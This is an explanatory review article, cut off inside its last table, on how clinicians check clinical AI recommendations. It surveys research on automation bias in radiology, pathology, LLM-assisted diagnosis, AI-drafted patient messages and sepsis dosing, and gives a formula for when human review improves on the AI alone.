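# Human review of clinical AI recommendations: informing clinicians, checking outputs and automation bias

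## What human review of clinical AI is and how it can fail

In human review of clinical AI, a clinician checks a software recommendation about a patient before anyone acts on it, and can change or reject it. A clinical AI tool may produce a diagnosis, a risk score, a treatment suggestion or draft text. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, the "final filter" between the tool and the patient. The agency adds that this arrangement assumes people will review effectively and consistently, but that they don't always do so.

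A few tools work without human review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist re-read the images at the point of care. The program detected the disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. In the other trials of image reading and detection that the review covers, a clinician made the final decision.

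### Where the check sits

When a radiologist opens a mammogram, software may show beside it a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologist studies the image and enters the same category or a different one. Most of the information needed to check the suggestion is on the screen. Some image tools only mark a spot, such as a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, which the doctor can easily check by looking at it.

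A risk score works differently, because clinicians review a patient only when it sends an alert. A program reads the vital signs and blood results in a hospital record, estimates the chance that the patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and sends an alert when the estimate is high. A nurse or doctor then goes to the bedside and decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. Hundreds of US hospitals used one such score, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Even a clinician who checked every alert perfectly would have had nothing to review in the missed episodes. The clinician would also have struggled to notice the pattern because, as Sánchez points out, alerts arrive one patient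 at a time, and nobody at a bedside can judge a tool's accuracy across a whole population.

The newest kind of tool is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A doctor can type in a case and get a proposed diagnosis, or open a patient's message and find a drafted reply to read, edit and send. This output may be the hardest to review, although it looks the easiest. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, so a doctor who cannot diagnose a case alone may be unable to check the LLM's answer. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. Drafted text poses a further problem because people remember information better when they have produced it themselves. AHRQ raises the concern that clinicians who let software write their notes may recall less about the patient, and a reviewer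 needs those details to notice that a draft has left something out.

When hospitals adopt clinical AI, people tend to claim that clinicians should be fully informed before they use a tool and that checking its output before acting is a safeguard. Being fully informed means having the tool's performance information, which covers its accuracy, the data its developers trained it on, the patients it is for and its known failures. The World Health Organization's principle is that "the final decision should remain with humans", and the EU's AI Act includes human oversight among its conditions for deploying diagnostic AI. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) calls these principles sound but warns that over-reliance threatens them in practice, and that the person nominally in charge may become less able to catch errors over time.

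Someone could support informing clinicians about AI tools and having a human check the outputs on ethical grounds alone, because professionals deserve to know what they are working with and patients deserve a human decision. The evidence on whether these measures also prevent harm is mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, and that the reason is often unclear.

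### Ways a review can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In their classic definition from the 1990s, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms). Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

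A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes one involving an automated drug-dispensing cabinet on a hospital ward. A doctor had ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, a drug for seizures, but the cabinet's screen showed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the medication record, assumed the screen was right and gave the diltiazem. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped badly.

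A clinician makes an omission error when they miss something because the tool did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might pass over a small tumour they would have found alone because the software did not mark it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is a problem for any tool used mainly to rule out disease.

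Automation complacency overlaps with automation bias, but it concerns how closely people monitor a system more than how they weigh its advice. The nurse at the cabinet saw the conflict and resolved it the wrong way. A complacent nurse, having seen the screen match the record on hundreds of mornings, would not have compared them at all. Complacent reviewers are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift, all of which are common in hospital work.

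The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a recommendation that was right. A doctor who answers seven false sepsis alerts in a morning and then dismisses the eighth, which is true, has under-relied on the tool, though with a score like Epic's the mistake is understandable. Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an LLM suggests a blood clot in the lung for two patients. The doctor finds that one has a swollen calf and a racing pulse, and orders a scan. The other had a clear scan an hour ago, so the doctor sets the suggestion aside. Sánchez associates calibrated reliance with forming one's own hypotheses before consulting the system, treating its output as one item of evidence and verifying any disagreement.

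### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. In the 1990s, researchers studied how people use imperfect automated aids in flight tasks, and the balance between omission and commission errors varied across studies. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) cites an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues that found a 55% omission rate and no commission errors, and two studies by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which commission errors were more common. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) classified over-reliance as "misuse" and also treated "disuse", or under-reliance, as a problem, so researchers recognised both problems early on.

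Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposes attention as the common cause of complacency and automation bias. A person with several jobs to do gives less attention to the one the machine is handling. This does no harm while the machine is right, but when it is wrong, the person does not examine the information that would reveal the error. On this account, over-reliance comes partly from how people divide their attention under load, and not only from credulity. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and bias in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

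If that last conclusion holds for clinicians, briefing them will do little to improve their checks. Goddard was less categorical. One study in her review suggested that training helps people recognise a system's errors, especially commission errors, while another implied that it has no effect on bias. She thought training more clearly reduced complacency. Practice and training are different, so the two reviews may not contradict each other on that point, but they do disagree about automation bias itself.

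Goddard's work established the concept of automation bias in medicine. She published part of it in 2012, with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, as a systematic review of 74 papers. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes the review's conclusion that the effect looks "fairly robust and generic". Goddard was more guarded in her thesis, where she wrote that few studies had set out to test how wrong advice affects clinicians, and that clinical researchers had spent far more effort on why doctors ignore decision aids.

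Her main figure comes from pooling four healthcare experiments. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (heart tracings) with or without a mistaken computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders. Participants made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%) with the erroneous computer output and 172 out of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), meaning that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

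### Bias, ignorance and sensible trust

The 42% matters as much as the 26% increase. Those participants made the same mistakes without computer advice, presumably because the tracings and orders were difficult. A clinician who accepts a wrong reading may therefore not have known the right one. An experimenter who counts every wrong answer that follows wrong advice as automation bias would mostly be counting other errors in these four studies.

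Goddard therefore took the clearest sign of bias to be the share of cases in which a clinician gives a correct answer, consults the system and then switches to an incorrect one. Four studies with that design found that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, from 2003, clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 21 of 272 cases. In a 2005 study, 7% of cases went from right to wrong after clinicians used the system, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%. These figures are uncertain because the studies reported the switches incidentally and did not control for people changing their minds for other reasons. They also describe text-based aids of twenty years ago, some of which were little more than reference sources. Later experiments that deliberately included wrong advice from modern AI have found much larger effects in some settings.

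Automation bias also differs from reasonable trust in a tool that is usually right. Suppose a tool is correct in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is correct in 80. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will be right in 95 cases, 15 more than without the tool. The five errors do not show that the doctor reasoned badly. A clinician shows automation bias when contrary evidence is available and they ignore it or give it too little weight, as the nurse did with the medication record.

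But the hospital was counting on this doctor to find those five errors, and the doctor will find none of them. A policy that makes sense for one person on a busy shift can defeat the purpose of the review. More reliable tools may make this worse. In the research that Goddard reviewed, people became more complacent when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable, and lower reliability could keep them more alert.

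### When the tool and the reviewer are wrong together

A second check is most useful when its errors are independent of the errors in the original. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and clinicians working alone are wrong in 20 of 100. If the errors were independent, clinicians alone would also get two of the AI's ten mistaken cases wrong, so a reviewer could catch at most the other eight. But if the AI's mistakes were mostly on hard cases, and clinicians alone got six of those ten wrong, a reviewer could catch at most four. That is half as many, even though the overall accuracy of the AI and the clinicians is the same in both scenarios.

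Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult to assess on a mammogram are also difficult for AI. In dermatology, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined skin images that both AI and experts got wrong. The experts judged some of these images to be of inadequate quality, which can mislead both the clinician and the AI.

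*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. Physicians gave the reference diagnosis as their first choice between 37% and 64% of the time, depending on how complex the cases were. In eight cases, all five AI systems were wrong, and in seven of those every physician response was wrong too. Selecting the cases that all five systems missed picks out the hardest ones, and a few may have had a debatable reference answer, so physicians probably share a smaller proportion of any single tool's errors. Doctorina, the study's main system, was wrong in 27 cases, but in 19 of those at least one other AI system was right.

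Clinicians and the tool can also make different errors, and then review works well. Goddard describes a study of computer-aided detection that found no automation bias. The study's author explained that the software's false alarms looked unlike the ones people raise, so readers had little trouble dismissing them. If a hospital can establish the correct answers, it can check how often its clinicians and tool make the same errors by having them answer the same cases separately and counting the errors they share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes such an audit but has not tried it in a working clinic, and its authors know of no current reporting standard for clinical AI that requires this count.

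Seeing the AI's answer can also make a reviewer less independent. In one of the electrocardiogram experiments that Goddard pooled, 17 of 56 residents who saw a mistaken computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who didn't see it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of routine care in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

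These two sources of shared error need different remedies. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has made a judgement can limit its influence on that judgement, but it doesn't help when the image is blurred. In that case, the clinician needs a better photograph or another test.

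## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

To test whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong, so most deliberately mix wrong advice with right advice. Right-advice accuracy is how often the clinician's final answer is right when the AI was right, wrong-advice accuracy is how often it is right when the AI was wrong, and unaided accuracy is how often clinicians are right on the same cases without the AI. Few experiments have measured all three, so their results are harder to compare than they seem.

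### Misread images

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada on chest X-rays. Physicians in the second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points more often.

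Doctors varied widely in how they handled wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. These shares imply that when the advice was wrong, the radiologists were right about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 38%. Some of the doctors who were wrong both times did well overall, and nothing the researchers recorded about the doctors predicted who would be misled. Each doctor received wrong advice only twice, so luck must explain part of the variation.

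The effect was larger in a study of mammograms. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

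These are the most alarming numbers in the field, but they have limits. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the readers with radiologists working without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the inexperienced readers would have misjudged alone. The measure is also strict, because it counted readers as wrong even if they moved only one step along the BI-RADS scale to match the AI.

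In a trial published in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, several hundred clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI, and 75.9% of the time with predictions from a standard model. With predictions from a systematically biased model, they were right 61.7% of the time, about 11 points lower than without AI.

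Some of Jabbour's participants also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction. Regulators had recently called for such explanations, hoping they would reduce the damage from model errors. Participants' accuracy with the biased model was 63.9% with explanations and 61.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. At least in this form, explanations therefore did little to help clinicians recognise a faulty model. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

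All three experiments tested for commission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that tested for omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. But the study did compare readers with their own unaided work, and the loss was nearly three times the one Jabbour measured.

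Pathologists changed their minds less readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's help. They used a working AI program and did not alter its output, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

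In 560 assessments with the AI, the experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with it only 67 times. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard found for older, text-based aids. But in most of the 560 assessments the expert could not have made this mistake, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. An expert who starts with the right answer and then sees a wrong one will switch to it more than 7% of the time. However, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate cell percentages by eye will not give the same number two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure how much their estimates vary.

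The AI also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Yet at the 25% threshold, more of their calls changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A laboratory that monitored only average error would have recorded an improvement while misclassifying slightly more samples.

### Faulty diagnoses and drafts

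Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. Nobody had to use the AI, and all could also use conventional diagnostic resources.

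Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

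Every participant had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The training evidently did not fully protect them from LLM errors. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the training.

AI-drafted messages may be easier to approve without careful checking than a diagnosis, because the text is ready to send. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,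 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed any given error. On average, each physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so many others must have edited a draft and left the error in. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. No group wrote replies from scratch, and physicians doing so might also have overlooked problems such as the signs of a clot. The study therefore measures how many errors pass through review, not how many the AI caused.

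### When the evidence contradicts the AI

Two recent experiments gave physicians the evidence they needed to overrule the AI, with very different results.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, invented a disease, a treatment and an AI that labelled each patient's sensitivity to the treatment as high or low. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. For each patient, they read the AI's label, decided whether to treat, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both the high- and low-sensitivity groups. Physicians could have discovered this by keeping track of the results.

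Participants treated 89% of the patients the AI labelled as having high sensitivity and 56% of those it labelled as having low sensitivity. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment. The label had inflated their estimate for the high-sensitivity group, while their estimate for the other group was about right.

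In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and they rated the useless treatment at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. The AI's labels don't fully explain these results. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway, and these physicians believed in it even for patients whom the AI had called unlikely to respond. The 20-point gap between the ratings shows the labels' influence. No physicians saw the patients without labels, so the experiments don't show what they would have concluded on their own.

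Vinas and colleagues offer a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, so deferring to it when choosing whom to treat was arguably sensible. This defence is weaker for their ratings of the treatment's effect, because they had just watched the patients' outcomes.

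Physicians did far better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis, each represented by a mannequin with a working monitor, a chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which were dangerously high or low in two of the six scenarios. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

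The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of 76 would have reached a patient. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior would most likely have rejected the dose. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Some of that is under-reliance and some may be ordinary disagreement, since nobody has established the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis and the physicians' own choices varied widely.

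Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked longer at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but did not look back at the monitor or the chart any more. They had already examined the patient and settled on a dose, so they presumably caught the bad advice because the AI's dose looked wrong next to their own. In one unsafe scenario per physician, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to talk the physician out of stopping the recommended dose. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted it.

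### Why the effects differ so much

Much of the variation in reported effects comes from differences in what the research teams compared, so an effect of 7% and one of 60 points can both be accurate.

| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 of 8 | Right advice | 38 to 40 points less accurate |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 40 | Right advice | 37 to 60 points less accurate |
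| Jabbour, respiratory failure | Biased model's predictions | Unaided work | 11 points less accurate |
| Eye-tracking study, mammograms | Cancers the AI missed | Unaided work | 32 points less sensitive |
| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | 3 of 6 | Right advice | 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tissue images | Substantial errors on about half | Own earlier estimate | 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong |
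| Biro, drafted messages | 4 of 18 | No comparison | Two-thirds of faulty drafts missed |
| Festor and colleagues, sepsis doses | 2 of 6 | Safe advice | 83% of unsafe advice stopped |

The measured effect of wrong advice is larger when it is compared with right advice than with unaided work, because the first comparison also includes the benefit of right advice. If doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 85% after right advice and 55% after wrong advice, the gap between right and wrong advice is 30 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 15 points from the unaided level. A hospital deciding whether to use a tool needs the 15-point figure, while the 30-point figure is useful for judging how strongly clinicians follow whatever advice they see.

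The 14-point difference in Qazi's trial is an average over six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed recommendations had no effect on physicians who did not read them, the loss among those who did was around 40 points. That is close to the published 40-point gap that Gaube and colleagues found with chest X-rays. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the two trials' published figures are not comparable without adjustment.

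The errors also differed in how easy they were to see. Festor and colleagues defined an unsafe dose as an extreme one, and they concede that this may have made physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they would be with subtler mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases with disease in places where readers often miss it, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Readers who did not know to look there, or did not use the viewer's tools to do so, had little basis for rejecting the suggestion. Clinicians depend most on the AI's advice in cases like these, where they are least able to check it.

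The frequency of errors may affect the results in either direction. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce. If errors keep reviewers alert, as the research that Goddard reviewed suggests, clinicians might catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened even in their study, where most drafts were sound and the physicians may have become less vigilant as they went along. But when a tool is seldom wrong, fewer mistakes could reach patients even if clinicians catch a smaller share of them. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

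Experience helps only to a degree. When the AI was wrong, very experienced mammogram readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than right. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell slightly with each step up in years of practice. In Gaube's study, radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than the other doctors, but their results differed just as much between right and wrong advice. They seem to have done better because they knew more, not because the advice influenced them less. In intensive care, junior physicians stopped nearly as much unsafe advice as senior ones (79% against 83%) and asked for a second opinion much more often (in 70% of cases against 28%). Junior doctors may therefore be safer reviewers when a senior colleague is nearby than when they are alone at night.

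Time pressure had a less obvious effect than the theory of divided attention predicts. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images, and the experts made 19 right-to-wrong switches with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few switches, the study could easily have missed a difference in their number. The experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it, and time pressure also moved their estimates further towards the AI in general. A countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a hospital shift well, because that pressure comes from the length of the worklist. Festor's physicians had no time limit and took about seven minutes per patient, which probably contributed to their good results.

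They had also chosen a dose before they saw the AI's. The pathologists had made their own assessments two weeks before seeing the AI's. The physicians in the X-ray and mammogram experiments saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. So clinicians decided first in the studies with the smaller effects, but those studies differ from the others in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether deciding first reduced the effect.

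### Automation bias or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnosis, dispute that trials like these show automation bias. If doctors given wrong advice make more mistakes than doctors given right advice, they argue, the trial shows only that wrong information leads to wrong answers. Bad advice from a colleague would have the same effect, so in their view the term "automation bias" attributes to automation something that happens whenever people take advice.

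The objection applies well to Qazi's trial because both groups received AI advice and differed only in whether that advice was sound. To test it, a researcher would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice and change only its apparent source.

Gaube and colleagues tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they believe it comes from an AI. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no detectable difference to diagnostic accuracy among either the radiologists or the other physicians. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it as much as advice they believed came from a human.

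Consistent with these findings, internal medicine faculty in a newer randomised study adopted the recommendations in a consultation at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026). This result is better evidence of how readily physicians take advice than of whether they catch mistakes in it. Before the experiments with the invented disease, Vinas and colleagues had run much the same task with members of the public, without presenting the classification as the work of an AI, and the false labels misled those participants too.

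The evidence so far suggests the objection is largely right about the cause, since nobody has shown that physicians follow a wrong answer more because a machine gave it. But the evidence is thin. Gaube's "radiologist" was a name above a block of text and could not answer questions or express doubt as a colleague in person would. A null result with two wrong suggestions per physician also does not rule out a modest difference.

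These label experiments do not cover omission errors either. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader sees an unmarked image, not a false statement. The ten screening readers looked less at the cancers the AI had missed. This is closer to Mosier's definition of automation bias than any count of wrong answers. A colleague who glanced at the film and said nothing might have the same effect, but the label studies did not test that.

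A reviewer who accepts a wrong dose has failed as a safeguard, whether the cause was deference to machines or deference to advice. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Making clinicians more sceptical of AI should help if the problem is too much faith in computers, but Gaube's radiologists were already sceptical and followed the advice anyway. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was predicted how much the labels swayed their treatment decisions.

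Human and AI advice also reach clinicians differently. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves. An AI tool can show its answer before they look, and can do so for every patient. A flaw in the software can also produce the same bad advice for every similar patient in the hospital, while a colleague's bad opinion usually affects one patient. Bad advice could therefore do more harm when it comes from software, even if clinicians are just as likely to accept it from a colleague.

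### From simulated cases to patients

An AI error harms a patient only if the clinician accepts it, someone acts on it, and nobody notices in time. Experiments with planted errors measure how often clinicians accept them. They don't measure how often the tool is wrong, because the researchers choose how many errors to plant, or what happens after a clinician accepts an error, because there is no patient. Biro's 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but the share of such errors that would injure patients could be smaller. A pharmacist might query the misspelt drug, or the child's parents might go to an emergency department when the vomiting got worse.

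Participants also behave differently when nothing is at stake. They may take less care with an invented patient, which would exaggerate automation bias. Or they may take more care, which would understate it, because they know they are being studied and have no pager or waiting patients to distract them. Written cases contain only what the researcher included, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

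Reports from working clinics sometimes differ from the simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots of AI-drafted messages used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. In simulation, by contrast, physicians sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. One explanation is that clinicians in a pilot can ignore the draft and write their own reply. But the pilots typically measured how much clinicians changed and how long the messages were, not whether errors remained, and physicians in Biro's study often edited a message without fixing its mistake.

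The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from breast screening. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it, and the trial's analysis established that the AI group did no worse. This suggests that readers were not overlooking many cancers the AI failed to flag, since that would have raised the interval-cancer rate.

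Readers in MASAI may still have made the kind of omission errors that the eye-tracking study found. The trial counted cancers but did not measure how readers behaved when the AI was wrong, so the additional cancers found with the AI's help could have obscured any such errors. MASAI also tested one AI system in one national programme, on a task where the AI's suggestions are easy to check. The trials of LLM-assisted diagnosis that Sánchez found all used written cases.

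## Calculating whether a review improves on the AI or the clinician alone

Reviewers can catch many of an AI's mistakes and still leave patients with worse answers than the AI alone would have, because they also overrule the AI when it is right. A hospital that has measured how often each happens can work out which effect is larger.

A review is successful if the clinician and the AI together are right more often than the AI alone and at least as often as clinicians working unaided. If they are no more accurate than the AI, the check takes up clinicians' time without improving the answers. If they are less accurate than unaided clinicians, the hospital would do better to switch the tool off. Which comparison matters more depends on what the hospital would do instead. If it would never let the AI act by itself, whether to use the tool depends on the comparison with unaided clinicians, and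 the comparison with the AI only shows how much accuracy is lost through the review.

### The formula

Suppose the AI is right in a proportion p of cases. Clinicians end up right in a proportion c of the cases where the AI was right (right-advice accuracy) and in a proportion w of the cases where it was wrong (wrong-advice accuracy). Their final accuracy over all cases is:

pc + (1 − p)w

Without a review, accuracy would be p. The review adds (1 − p)w, which is the AI errors that clinicians correct, and takes away p(1 − c), which is the right answers that they overrule. So it beats the AI alone only if (1 − p)w is greater than p(1 − c). The two are equal when:

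p = w / (w + 1 − c)

If the AI is more accurate than this break-even value, the review makes the results worse than the AI's own.

In this invented example, clinicians accept 97% of the AI's right recommendations (c = 0.97) and correct 40% of its wrong ones (w = 0.40). The table shows what happens to 10,000 patients as the AI becomes more accurate while c and w stay the same.

| AI accuracy | AI errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Final accuracy |
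| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 800 | 240 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 400 | 270 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 200 | 285 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 40 | 297 | 96.4% |

Review breaks even when the AI is 93% accurate (0.40/0.43). At 95% accuracy, the AI makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so overruling 3% of the right ones adds more errors than correcting 40% of the wrong ones removes.

Suppose the same clinicians are right 88% of the time unaided. With the 80% accurate AI, the review is right 85.6% of the time, which is better than the AI alone but leaves patients worse off than if the clinicians had never seen its output. With the 95% accurate AI, the review is much more accurate than the clinicians alone and slightly less accurate than the AI alone. A report that gave only one of these comparisons could make either review look like a success.

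For a tool that only sends alerts, the calculation has to count the absence of an alert as a recommendation to do nothing. Otherwise p leaves out the cases the tool missed, which were the larger problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, and w leaves out any of those cases that clinicians found themselves.

### Applying it to the mammogram readers

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides real values for c and w. The purported AI suggested the right BI-RADS category for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, an accuracy of 70%. The average reader in each group would then have performed as follows.

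| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected, of 12 | Right suggestions overruled, of 28 | Final accuracy | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 2.4 | 5.7 | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 3.0 | 5.2 | 64% | 57% |
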